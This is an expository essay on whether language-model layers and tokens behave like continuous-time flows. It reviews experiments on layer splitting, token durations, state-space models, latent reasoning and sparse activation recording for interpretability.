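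If layers were small steps, we would expect a model to tolerate swapping them. If two layers apply linear updates A and B to the state, the difference between the two orders is BA − AB. When each update changes the state by at most 10 percent, swapping the layers changes the result by at most 2 percent. But two layers that read and write completely separate parts of the state can also be swapped, however large and sudden their changes are. The sensitivity of the layers at both ends is harder to reconcile with small steps, and Fernando and Guitchounts also found that the state moves fastest in the last third.

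A model's layers can fall into stages and still follow a smooth path, depending on how many layers each transition takes. A change of rule spread over ten layers could be smooth, but one that happens between two neighbouring layers could not.

One well-documented change between layers is abrupt. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few entries in the residual stream can be up to 100,000 times larger than others, on a handful of tokens such as the first in the text. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, these values appear within a single early layer, stay almost constant through most of the network, and shrink again near the end. Their size hardly depends on the text. They act as a kind of fixed setting and draw attention towards the tokens that carry them.

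A jump this large is hard to describe as one small step along a path. After the jump, the large values dominate the vector and barely change, like the 10 in the table, so they push the cosine similarity of neighbouring states close to 1 whatever the other entries do. A researcher who averages over all tokens and entries could therefore report an abrupt break at one layer followed by a long smooth stretch, even though a few numbers cause both. Measuring with and without those entries would show how much of the smoothness they account for.

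### Splitting the layers of a current model

None of these measurements tests what a model would do with smaller steps. Applying a layer once turns x into x + F(x), where F(x) is the layer's update. Applying it twice at half strength gives

x + ½F(x) + ½F(x + ½F(x))

The two results differ by half the change in F between the starting point and the halfway point. Splitting a layer thus tests whether it would make nearly the same update if the state had already moved halfway. In the example with the switching entry, the update to that entry is −2 times its value. The first half-step takes it from 1 to 0 and the second leaves it at 0, whereas the original layer takes it to −1. The state becomes (10, 0) instead of (10, −1). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.995, even though the first is missing the "no".

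The nearest thing to this test on a recent language model comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*. Their aim was to improve finished models without retraining them. They regard each layer as one Euler step, and reason that several shorter steps should be more accurate. In one experiment, they did this separately for each of four middle layers in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28. They also tried more accurate solvers on the same layers, including RK4 and the midpoint method, which uses the rate of change halfway through a step. The scores are averages over 16 benchmarks:

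| How the model computed each of the four layers | Average score |
|---|---|
| One full step (the original model) | 55.6 |
| Two half-steps | 56.3 |
| Four quarter-steps | 55.2 |
| Six steps of one sixth | 55.0 |
| One step with the midpoint method | 54.2 |
| One step with RK4 | 54.2 |

Splitting the layers hardly affected the scores. Chen and colleagues warn that differences of less than a point on these 16 benchmarks are not reliable, and the small gain from two half-steps did not appear on a larger test of general knowledge. The result is roughly what one would expect if these four layers approximated a flow.

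The more accurate solvers lowered the score by about 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layers do not form a smooth differential equation. Training may instead have compensated for the error of a single Euler step, as in the small networks tested by Ott and colleagues and by Queiruga and colleagues. Either way, the four layers do not behave like a numerical solution that improves with accuracy, though the drop was small compared with the collapse of some image models.

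Chen and colleagues more often treated several layers as one large step and split that. With four middle layers as the unit, two half-steps raised the average by about 0.5 points. With six layers they lowered it by 0.8, and with all 28 the average fell from about 55.5 to 27.8. The 28-layer result does not test whether layers are small steps, because treating the entire network as one step gives the first layer a blend of the original token vector and the network's final state, an input it never receives in normal use. Even if the 28 layers are 28 steps along a path, there is no reason to expect all of them together to work as one step.

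Their main method combines the result of the shorter steps with that of the original step. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, it raised the score by more than 0.3 points in 27 and made little difference in 12. The largest gain was 2.6 points, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions. These gains may be useful, but they are not evidence that the layers follow a flow. If the layers followed one closely, smaller steps would not change the answers, but a higher score means that some answers changed.

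Repeating layers at full strength extends the path instead of refining it. Chen and colleagues found that running four layers of a smaller Qwen3 model four times in each pass, without reducing their strength, lowered its score by about 10 points. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports that simple repetition makes pretrained models worse, and links this to states that leave the range the later layers normally receive. The same result would be expected if the layers followed a smooth path, because following the path for longer leads to a different state.

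Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, tested a loop on the larger Qwen3-8B, again without retraining. The loop ran nine of the model's 36 layers a second time. Accuracy rose from 89.4 to 91.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 76.0 to 76.6 percent on MATH-500, which is harder. Neither change was statistically significant. They had searched for a stretch of layers that could be looped with little harm to accuracy, so the result does not show what looping an average layer would do.

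The tolerance seems to extend beyond a few favourable layers. In Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues tried 16 different groups of four layers, and 13 gave a small improvement when split as a block. For seven of nine models, the best group was centred between 45 and 60 percent of the way through. This agrees with the earlier finding that the middle layers tolerate changes best, but it also limits what a steady benchmark score can show, because a model that still works after losing a middle layer may also work when that layer is split badly.

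To show convincingly that the layers follow a flow, a researcher would have to split every layer, including the sensitive ones at both ends, into two steps, then four, then eight. The states after each original layer and the final next-token probabilities should converge to values close to the original model's, and RK4 should converge to the same values. The researcher could then repeat the test with weights that change gradually from one layer's values to the next.

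Neither Chen and colleagues nor Sukthanker and Cameron split every layer separately, and both report benchmark scores rather than how far the states or probabilities moved. Splitting every layer and measuring these changes would take little compute. Qwen3-1.7B needs about 4 gigabytes of memory, and Chen and colleagues could run all 16 benchmarks on it in about two hours on a single chip.

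## Whether anything happens between tokens

A language model's state also changes along the text, from one token to the next. In an ordinary transformer, the key-value cache stays unchanged between forward passes, so there is no intermediate state between the fourth token and the fifth. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) nevertheless argue, based on experiments with trained models, that these models treat a sentence as a function of continuous time. The question arises differently for models whose update rules come from continuous-time equations and for models that go through many hidden steps before producing a token.

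### Giving each token a duration

Marro and colleagues hypothesize that a sentence is a series of samples, taken at whole-number times, of a function defined at every moment. They acknowledge that infinitely many functions would fit the samples, and choose the simplest, a step function that holds each token's vector for an interval and then switches to the next token's vector. The length of the interval is the token's duration, which is 1 for every token in ordinary text.

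Ordinary attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' values. If wₛ is the exponential of the score between the current query and token s's key, and vₛ is that token's value, the result is

(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Marro and colleagues replace both sums with integrals over time. Because the staircase is flat within each token, the integrals turn back into sums, with each term multiplied by the token's duration Dₛ:

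(D₁w₁v₁ + D₂w₂v₂ + …) / (D₁w₁ + D₂w₂ + …)

When every duration is 1, the formula is the same as the original, so the method works on already trained models without changing their weights. The software adds the logarithm of the duration to each attention score. A token's position becomes the sum of the durations before it, so positions can be fractional.

### Shortened apples

In the main example, the prompt quotes the word "apple" four times and asks how many fruits the sentence mentions. All six models that Marro and colleagues studied answered 4. The researchers then reduced the duration of all four occurrences of "apple" together. As the duration fell, Llama 3 8B's most probable answer changed from 4 to 3, then to 2, then to 1, and the probabilities moved gradually from one answer to the next.

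They repeated this on 200 counting tasks and noted how many different numbers became the most probable answer at some duration. They argue that there should be only one if the model is discrete, because the number of tokens never changes. The average was 2.9, with about 3.6 for the two Llama models and just under 2 for Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The average excludes the roughly one-fifth of cases in which a model split the repeated word into several tokens.

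Shortening whole sentences had a similar effect. In one passage, Alice buys milk, an apple, a potato and a loaf of bread, with one sentence for each item. As those sentences got shorter, Llama 3 answered as though she had bought fewer things. When asked how many steps the task needed in each of 200 how-to tutorials, the models gave an average of 3.05 different answers per tutorial.

The two percentages are not directly comparable because the 190 percent figure includes any number as a distinct answer, whereas the 205 percent figure includes only numbers from 1 to the true count. Under the stricter rule, the figure for the counting tasks is 170 percent. Neither figure takes account of the order of the answers, so a model that went from 4 to 1 to 3 as the words shrank would score the same as one that counted down steadily.

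### Half a token or half as many tokens

Duration enters the calculation as a weight, and a weight can also stand for a number of copies. Suppose an attention head gives equal scores to eight tokens, of which four are apples. The table shows what happens to the apples' share of the attention, and to the position of the next word if the first apple is at position 0:

| Input | Apples' share | Position of the next word |
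|---|---|---|
| Four apples at full duration | 4/8 = 1/2 | 4 |
| Four apples at half duration | 2/6 = 1/3 | 2 |
| Two apples at full duration | 2/6 = 1/3 | 2 |
| Four apples at quarter duration | 1/5 | 1 |
| One apple at full duration | 1/5 | 1 |

Four half-length apples together have the same share as two ordinary ones, and the next word falls at the same position. A real model could still distinguish the two inputs, because the apples sit at different positions and each attends to a different set of earlier tokens, so their states diverge after the first layer. But the altered input resembles a sentence with two apples in these two important respects, so 2 is an unsurprising answer.

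Engineers who work on image models use the same formula with no reference to time. *Token Merging* (2022) speeds up a vision transformer by merging similar patches of a picture into one token. A merged token would normally have too little influence, so the method adds the logarithm of the number of patches, s, to its attention score. According to the paper, the effect is "as if you'd have s copies of the key". This larger weight doesn't mean that the token lasts longer than its neighbours, since all the patches come from one still picture. *Prune-and-Merge* (2026) uses the same correction for the same reason.

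The share matters for counting because attention computes an average, while counting needs a sum (*Counting Like Transformers*, 2024). *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) proves that a simplified transformer gives "10" and "1100" the same representation because the two strings have the same proportions of ones and zeros. The simplified transformer lacks position information and the rule that tokens attend only to earlier ones. Real models have both, but they still have to work out a count from shares and positions, and shortening the apples changes the shares and the positions.

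A model could count the apples without using their duration. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) gives a construction in which the last apple attends only to apples. Each of the four gets a weight of 1/4, and an MLP inverts that to recover 4. If all four have half the duration, each weight is 0.5 divided by a total of 2, which is still 1/4, so a model that counted only in this way would still answer 4. The tested models' answers change, which suggests that they compare the apples with other tokens, use positions, or do both.

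The experiments cannot separate these possibilities, because shortening a token also moves everything after it closer. Another of Marro and colleagues' tests suggests that the positions matter. When they moved a whole sentence along by up to ten positions, the output hardly changed, as expected in models that mostly use the distances between tokens. When they stretched or shrank every token in the sentence by the same factor, the output changed visibly. But a factor shared by all the tokens cancels out of the attention formula, since it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. Unless the software left some token at its original length, such as the marker that opens a text, the change must have come from the positions. A cleaner version of the apple experiment would alter only the weights, keeping the positions at whole numbers, and then alter only the positions.

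### What a discrete reading predicts

Marro and colleagues conclude that their results are incompatible with a discrete interpretation of how language models behave. The results are incompatible with the view that a model treats each token as an indivisible symbol and counts those symbols, but they are compatible with the view that the state exists only at computed steps. A computed step can use any number as an input, including an attention weight of 0.5, and changing that number can change the result.

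The altered model also computes no extra states. A sentence of 20 tokens produces 20 states at each layer whether its tokens have a duration of 1 or 0.5. The model calculates nothing halfway through a token, and the staircase is constant within each token and jumps at the boundaries. Even if the hypothesis about sentences were right, it would not describe a state that evolves from one token to the next.

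The hypothesis also weakens the contrast that the experiment relies on. If ordinary text consists of readings of the function at whole-number times, then four half-length apples, which last two units in total, would yield only two apples. The altered input would then correspond to the discrete sentence with two apples, for which 2 is the right answer.

Another experiment shows that token boundaries matter. When asked for the sum of 24 and 13, Llama 2 begins its answer with "3", for 37. When the researchers shortened the duration of the "1" and the "3" in 13, the prediction moved to "2", as though the model were adding a one-digit number. They repeated the test on 100 word problems, shortening each of the two numbers in turn. For five models, the digits that fit a one-digit addition became more probable than the correct digit at some duration in 92 to 100 percent of the usable cases, compared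 with 29 percent for Llama 3. Llama 3 represents a two-digit number as a single token, so it had no separate digit tokens to shorten.

These models were never trained on half a token and could have produced nonsense, but they usually gave sensible answers that changed gradually. This is good evidence that a model's output varies smoothly with its input, even for inputs well outside those it receives in use. Marro and colleagues suggest that the behaviour may arise because neural networks are smooth functions, which would explain it without any notion of time.

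### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues also replaced a word with a vector on the straight line from "apples" to "bananas" and asked Llama 3 whether the result was red. The answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked whether it was a fruit, the answer was "yes" at every point on the line. When they asked for its most common colour, the answer went from red to green to yellow. Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B also gave green in the middle.

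Green belongs to neither end of the line. In a larger test with 50 pairs of objects, the probability of "yes" or "no" left the range between its two end values by at least 0.05 in about 21 percent of the usable cases. Marro and colleagues take this to mean that models assign a meaning of their own to the vectors in between. A simpler explanation is that apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so green might be the most likely answer when the evidence for red and for yellow is weak. Either way, the experiment concerns the space of possible inputs. The researchers chose each blend by hand and ran the model separately on it, and a model processing a sentence does not pass through these blends between one word and the next.

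Smooth changes can also be very steep. For each pair of objects, Marro and colleagues divided the steepest rate of change by the total range of the output. The average was 6.2, whereas a constant rate of change would give 1. An S-shaped curve with a steepness of 6.2 would climb from about 8 percent to 92 percent within the middle fifth of the line and be almost flat over most of the rest.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied this pattern in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*. They took two prompts, recorded the last token's state after the first layer for each, and replaced one state with a blend that moved toward the other in 50 small increments. Then they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final state had moved. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The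 final state hardly moved at first, then changed sharply, then hardly moved again. For prompts with similar continuations, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate.

Janiak and colleagues call the flat areas stable regions. They tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the Qwen2 and OLMo families, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights. The jumps were sharper in larger models and sharpened during training, while models with random weights showed almost straight lines. They saw similar results in several other families, but not in Gemma.

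Researchers disagree about what causes the flat areas. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) describes zones between natural activations where the model stretches small differences, actively keeping the natural states apart. On this account, the later layers correct small errors. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) supports the idea but warns that the flat areas might instead reflect a more general robustness acquired in training.

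For the question about time, the shape of the curve matters more than its cause. A network built from smooth functions can produce an output that looks like a switch, so the same architecture could produce both the gradual change in Marro and colleagues' plots and the abrupt one in Janiak and colleagues'. In both cases, the horizontal axis shows a setting that the researcher controls, not time, and each point comes from a separate complete forward pass.

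### Models that begin with a differential equation

State-space models are an alternative to attention whose designers started from continuous time. They update a fixed-size state at every token, so it doesn't grow with the length of the text as a key-value cache does. *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces* (2021) introduced an influential version called S4, whose successors include the Mamba family. Several large recent models combine Mamba-2 or similar layers with attention, according to *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026).

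The underlying equation is dh/dt = Ah + Bu, where h is the state, u is the input, and A and B are learned. The simplest case has a decay rate of 1:

dh/dt = −h + u

With no input, the state is multiplied by e^(−Δ) over a time Δ. One step of 0.5 leaves e^(−0.5), or 0.607, of the state. Each of two 0.25 steps leaves 0.779, and 0.779 × 0.779 is also 0.607. Euler's method would give 0.5 with one step and 0.5625 with two. The exponential rule therefore passes the step-refinement test exactly, which a Neural ODE would do only with an exact solver.

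An input that stays constant during the step is almost as easy to handle. The gap between h and u shrinks at rate 1, so after a time Δ it is e^(−Δ) times its original size. Rearranging gives the update

new h = e^(−Δ) · h + (1 − e^(−Δ)) · u

If h is 1 and u is 2, a step of 0.5 gives 1.393. Two steps of 0.25 give 1.221 and then the same 1.393.

The model's equation determines the middle value, 1.221, so there is more reason to say it exists than to say a transformer has a state at layer 7.5. But a program that takes one step of 0.5 per token never computes 1.221, and its next step uses only 1.393.

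The equation also suits some data better than others. The S4 paper reports results on recordings of spoken words and on Wikipedia text. A sound wave has values between the microphone's readings, so a step in the model corresponds to a real interval of time, but there is no such interval between two words on a Wikipedia page.

### What the time step became

Later designs have moved away from the equation in two ways. One concerns accuracy. Lahoti and colleagues point out that the paper on the original Mamba states the exact rule for constant inputs, but that the released code for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 uses a shortcut. It multiplies the input by Δ where the exact rule has 1 − e^(−Δ). Mamba-3 blends the current input with the previous one, using a blending weight that the model computes from the data. Here is how the three rules handle the example with h = 1 and u = 2, if Mamba-3 weights both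 inputs equally:

| Rule | One step of 0.5 | Two steps of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact for constant inputs (S5) | 1.393 | 1.393 |
| Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 | 1.607 | 1.496 |
| Mamba-3 with equal weights | 1.410 | 1.398 |

The shortcut is the least faithful to the equation, and halving its step noticeably changes the result. Mamba-3's rule is much closer, but only when the blending weight is near one half. Lahoti and colleagues found that the model performed better when they did not enforce this condition, so they left the weight unconstrained and accepted a small error in solving the equation.

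The other change is that the step size in the Mamba models doesn't represent a length of time. In S4 the step size is a number learned in training, as *Structured State Space Decoder for Speech Recognition and Synthesis* (2022) explains. The Mamba models compute a new step size, Δ, from each token. A large Δ makes the state forget quickly and take in more of the current token, and a small Δ does the opposite. With a decay rate of 1, a Δ of 0.1 preserves 90 percent of the old state, and a Δ of 2 preserves 14 percent.

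In *TIDES*, Soydan, Bessa and colleagues (2026) describe Mamba's step size as a learned gate that is no longer tied to physical time. This is a drawback for data with irregular gaps, such as hospital measurements, where the length of a gap carries information. In S5, another descendant of S4, the actual gap still sets the step size, up to a learned scale. Their model, also called TIDES, sets the step size the same way but lets each input change the rate of decay, which gives it some of Mamba's flexibility.

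They compared the three approaches on a simulated row of 40 detectors that light up when a flash hits them and then fade at one of three speeds, depending on the zone. They trained the models on some time steps and tested them on others outside that range. S5 worked at the new time steps but could not represent three fading speeds at once. A simplified Mamba learned the speeds but made large errors at the new time steps. TIDES learned all three speeds and also worked at the new time steps.

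This experiment can test whether a model follows a process between its readings, because the simulated detector's glow has a true value halfway between two readings. A model that steps correctly over 0.5 units should also step correctly over 0.25. Nobody can run the same check on text, because there is no true value halfway between "The" and "dog".

The continuous-time form affects what these models can learn. For example, a model could track whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones by flipping the sign of its state at every 1. But the decay factor e^(−Δ) is always positive, so a single decaying number can't change sign unless the input changes it. Mamba-2 has this limitation. Lahoti and colleagues overcame it in Mamba-3 by pairing the numbers in the state and letting each pair rotate, so that a 1 can turn the pair by half a circle. On tests of simple arithmetic,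 Mamba-3 was almost perfect, while Mamba-2 and a version of Mamba-3 without rotation did no better than guessing.

The same obstacle prevents any flow on a line from turning x into −x, and adding a dimension removes it in both cases. But the path of the rotation doesn't affect the output, because half a turn and one and a half turns bring the pair to the same place.

### Hidden steps before a visible token

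Some models do a lot of computation between one visible token and the next. Recurrent-depth models, for example, run the same group of layers several times before they make a prediction. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping et al., 2025) describes one with 3.5 billion weights. Two layers process the input, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly, and two more layers produce the output. The block starts from a random vector and receives the processed input again on each repetition. Because the number of repetitions varied during training, a user can choose how many to run.

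With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 32 × 4 + 2 = 132 layers, or 264 sublayer updates, although the model stores weights for only eight layers. The program computes the state after each update and could save every one, but it has no state between the seventh repetition and the eighth. Someone who sees only the text might still describe these updates as happening between tokens.

The idea of an attractor applies better to this block than to an ordinary stack of layers, because the block has the same weights each time. But even if the state settles as the repetitions continue, its path need not be continuous. For example, starting from 0, the rule s′ = 3 − s/2 gives 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2 from alternate sides. No continuous flow on a line can do this, because the state would have to pass through 2, where the rule leaves it unchanged.

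A step-refinement test is easier to set up here than in an ordinary transformer because each repetition can be replaced with two at half strength, without inventing weights for the depths between layers.

Ordinary reasoning models write out their intermediate steps as tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao et al., 2024) describes a latent-reasoning model, which is trained to do some of those steps without writing them out. At those steps, the model feeds the last layer's output vector straight back in as the next input instead of reducing it to a single sampled token.

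The word "continuous" in the title refers to the vector's values. The vector can be anything in a high-dimensional space, including blends that match no word. It resembles the mixture of apples and bananas in this way, except that the researchers trained the model to use such inputs. The model still runs in steps. Each hidden thought takes one forward pass, so a model that has six of them before its next visible word has run six passes that don't appear in the transcript.

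In both designs, the number of visible tokens is a poor measure of how many steps the model has taken. The model may produce one token after a single pass through the layers and another after dozens of repetitions. A researcher who records one state per visible token would therefore sample the model's steps at uneven intervals, even though the readings look evenly spaced in the text.

### How a small difference grows from token to token

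In ordinary generation, too, the state can change in ways that don't show in the text. Jaca and colleagues followed pairs of runs of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The two runs in each pair had the same prompt but differed by a tiny random change to its starting vectors. The model always took the most probable token, so random sampling could not make the runs diverge.

In about 90 percent of the pairs, the two runs at first produced identical text. During this period, the difference between their states persisted, and by some measures it shrank. Then the runs chose different tokens, and the distance between their states jumped. Jaca and colleagues fitted the exponential growth that textbooks associate with chaos to these distances, but the fit was generally poor because most of the separation happened in jumps.

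When the program always picks the most probable token, a disturbance changes the text only if it changes which token ranks first. If the two best candidates have logits of 5.00 and 4.99, raising the second by 0.005 has no effect on the text, but raising it by 0.02 changes the word. After that, the runs have different tokens in their caches, and every later pass starts from different inputs. Picking a single token also limits what Marro and colleagues' smooth responses can mean in practice, because the probability of "2" may rise gradually as the apples shrink, but the program still adds either a whole "2" or a whole "3" to the text.

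Jaca and colleagues then restricted the model's attention to a window of recent tokens to see how the disturbance travels. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With intermediate windows, they often stayed together permanently, because the altered prompt dropped out of the window before it had changed any word. With large windows, which kept the prompt in view, they separated after a delay. This supports the view that attention to stored results carries the disturbance forward, one computed step at a time. These experiments used a single small model, so the proportions may differ in other models.

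The jumps became harder to see when the researchers compared the generated text instead of the model's own states. They used a separate program to turn each sentence into a single vector, then compared those vectors across the two runs. The runs now appeared to drift apart more gradually. Jaca and colleagues attribute this to the averaging of many tokens into one vector, so the underlying choice of a different word was still as abrupt as before.

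## What is missed when only some layers and tokens are recorded

Researchers who have a model's weights could save every state it computes, but most save states from only a few layers, and often for only one token. How much they miss depends on how long information stays in the residual stream and on whether they can tell from the saved states where it came from.

### The cost of a full record

In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, each stored in two bytes, saving one residual-stream state per layer takes about 262 kilobytes per token. For a million tokens, about as much text as ten novels, that is 262 gigabytes. Also saving the state between each layer's two sublayers doubles the total.

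Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a vector as a sum of a few learned features, takes far more than a million tokens. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained each SAE on 500 million tokens. A full record of the 32-layer model over that many tokens would fill 131 terabytes. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) used a billion tokens and recomputed the activations during training instead of storing them on disk.

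The SAEs are also large. An SAE for vectors of 4,096 numbers has about 537 million weights if it has 65,536 features, the number Poduval and colleagues used. Training one for each of 32 layers would produce 17 billion weights in total, more than twice as many as an eight-billion-weight model has. Poduval and colleagues used only layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 of Pythia-1.4B, and every fourth, sixth or eighth layer in part of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

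A program that analyses the states while the model computes them doesn't need to store them. Damirchi and colleagues built a small classifier that reads every layer and token of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier took 10.5 milliseconds to run, in addition to the model's 64 milliseconds. But anyone who later wants to look for something new needs either the stored states or another run of the model.

### A vector that comes and goes

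Suppose a prompt asks which currency people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In an imaginary model, layer 10 adds a vector for "France" to the last token's residual stream. Layer 12 uses that vector to add one for "euro", and layer 14 subtracts "France" again, perhaps to make room for something else.

| State after layer | Amount of "France" | Amount of "euro" |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
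| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 14 | 0 | 1 |
| 16 | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who records layers 8 and 16 sees "euro" appear and finds no "France" in either state. She might conclude that the model has memorised a direct link between the tower and the currency. As in the undersampled systems that Danks and Plis studied, an indirect effect looks direct. The two explanations predict different behaviour if the prompt says that France has adopted a new currency. A model that goes through "France" could apply the change to any French landmark, but a memorised link wouldn't help it do so.

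A vector can also become hard to find without any layer removing it. Lawson and colleagues found that the average length of the state grows with depth. If a vector stays at length 1 while the state grows from length 10 to length 50, the vector goes from a tenth of the state's length to a fiftieth. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that keeps only the strongest features may then drop the vector.

Suppose a short-lived feature is present after w consecutive layers, and a researcher records every k-th layer, starting at random from one of the first k. If w is at most k, the chance of recording the feature is w/k, because w of the k possible starting points put a recording where the feature is present. If w is larger than k, the chance is 1.

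| Layers the feature lasts | Recording every 2nd layer | Every 4th | Every 8th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

"France" is present after layers 10, 11, 12 and 13, so recording every eighth layer from a random starting layer would include it half the time. The formula covers only whether the feature is in the record, and a probe or SAE still has to detect it. Researchers also rarely choose layers at random. If they always choose layer 16, they will miss any feature that occurs only at layers 10 to 13, however many prompts they use.

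### Features that last for one layer

Lawson and colleagues trained a single SAE on the residual stream from every layer, which let them examine whether trained models have such short-lived features. Each layer's vector was a separate training example, so the same feature could be active at layer 3, at layer 20 or at both. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on, as it would if the residual stream preserved what earlier layers had written.

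For a given token, many features were active at only one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. Across ten million tokens, most features were active at several layers. Lawson and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over the layers and found that the variance within a single token was only about 1 to 10 percent of the variance for the same feature across all tokens. A feature with a standard deviation of five layers across all tokens would typically have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 to 1.6 layers within one token.

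If a feature lasts for one layer and that layer varies randomly between texts, recording every eighth layer captures one occurrence in eight on average. Over 20 independent occurrences, the chance of capturing at least one is about 93 percent. A researcher would probably discover that the feature exists but think it much rarer than it is. She could conclude very little from its absence in the record of one particular token.

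A feature that becomes inactive may still be present, however. In most of these experiments, the SAE kept only the 32 strongest features for each vector, so a feature that ranked 33rd would count as inactive. Later layers might also carry the same information in a different direction, which a different feature would pick up. Lawson and colleagues checked for this by first applying a learned transformation that brings each layer's vectors closer to the last layer's format. Features then spread over slightly more layers for a single prompt, but the overall finding was similar.

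The SAEs also reproduced each layer's state imperfectly. Replacing the real state with the SAE's version raised the model's prediction loss by 0.40 to 0.57 for the Pythia models and by 1.48 for Gemma 2 2B. The results are therefore good evidence that the features SAEs find are often short-lived, but weaker evidence that the information in the model's state is short-lived.

Neighbouring states were still similar overall, and more so in larger models. The earlier measurements of smoothness showed that most of a vector can stay nearly constant while small parts of it change.

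### How much an earlier layer predicts

To test how well a later layer's state can be calculated from an earlier one, Poduval and colleagues fitted an affine map, which multiplies the earlier vector by a matrix and adds a constant. In both Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, the map explained a large share of the variation in the later state, so recording both layers may be partly redundant. In Gemma, that share fell as the distance between the layers grew, so new material builds up across the layers that a sparse record skips.

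They then trained what they call a residualised SAE for each later layer, using only what the map failed to predict. It rebuilds the full state by adding its output to the map's prediction.

In Pythia-1.4B, ordinary SAEs reproduced 82 to 90 percent of the variance in the original states, and residualised ones 78 to 86 percent. Poduval and colleagues also replaced the model's states at all four layers with the rebuilt ones and measured its cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that come next. When they built each replacement from the unmodified model's activations, the residualised SAEs gave lower cross-entropy at every setting, despite reproducing less of the variance. The lowest value was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the original model.

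The test is harder when each replacement affects the states that reach the next one. In this harder test on Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when few features were active, and residualised SAEs did better when many were. In Gemma, cross-entropy rose by 0.74 to 1.09 with residualised SAEs and by 1.59 to 2.37 with ordinary ones. However, ordinary SAEs usually did better when the researchers tried to delete a misleading association without harming useful information.

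These results suggest that some of a later layer's additions affect the output more than their size implies. They also show that the information in four recorded layers overlaps, because each layer carries forward much of what came before it.

A later recorded state can be highly predictable from an earlier one even when something happened in between. In the Eiffel Tower example, an affine map might predict "euro" at layer 16 perfectly from the state at layer 8, because French landmarks always lead to "euro" in this model. "France" would still be missing from both states and from the difference between the real layer 16 state and the prediction.

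### Reading movement as well as position

The difference between two consecutive states shows what a layer added, which neither state shows alone. Damirchi and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, on these differences for every token and layer. The network judged whether a candidate answer to a question was correct. They reasoned that subtraction would remove whatever stays the same from layer to layer, such as the answer's wording, which a probe can wrongly use as a sign of correctness.

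In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, the network was trained on one benchmark and tested on eight others. For each of eight different training sets, its average accuracy was higher than that of a linear probe on the middle layer, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

This comparison can't show that movement is more informative than position, because the network saw every layer and the probe saw one. For three training sets, Damirchi and colleagues also gave the same kind of network the states themselves. These are the average accuracies on the other benchmarks, in percent:

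| Training set | Probe on one layer | Movement, all layers | Position, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 70.5 | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 71.0 | 76.3 | 76.6 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts applied to everyday cases) | 65.1 | 76.8 | 69.9 |

Position transferred better from two of the three training sets, though only barely from ARC-Easy, and movement transferred much better from the third, OpenBookQA. Damirchi and colleagues attribute movement's advantage there to background text in the prompts, which could mislead a network that sees whole states. In a separate test on toxic language, movement transferred better than position in three of four models. Most of the gain over the probe therefore seems to come from reading more of the computation with a more flexible classifier, while using movement instead of position helps in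 some cases and hurts in others.

A complete list of the residual stream's states and a complete list of the changes between them contain nearly the same information. Because the residual stream is a running total, the list of changes leaves out only the starting state. For example, if the changes are +2 and −1, the states could be 0, 2 and 1, or 10, 12 and 11.

A later paper from the same institute, *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), argues that movement "under-determines the computation", because the same change can mean different things in different states. Its detector keeps the movement reader and adds two limited descriptions of position: the direction of the state at six layers, and which of 128 learned regions the answer's last token falls into.

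Trained on ARC-Challenge and tested on seven other reasoning benchmarks, the probe averaged 64.1 percent, the movement reader 63.2 percent and the combined detector 75.2 percent. Across six training sets, the combined detector beat the probe by 10 to 21 points and the movement reader by 7 to 12. A movement reader four times as wide still scored below the combined detector.

This is good evidence that position helps a trained classifier, but weaker evidence that the movements lack the information, because a classifier might fail to add up the changes or to recognise the starting token from what the first layers did to it. Either way, the practical advice is to keep some positions alongside the movements.

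The accuracies depend heavily on the set-up. For the movement reader trained and tested on ARC-Challenge with Llama 3.1 8B, Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2 percent, while *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* reports 62.2 percent. Comparisons within each paper are therefore more reliable than those between them.

Reading a model's output sometimes works better than reading its internal state. On three sets of factual statements in which each wrong option changes a single fact, choosing the option the model gave the highest probability beat the combined detector by 5 to 14 points.

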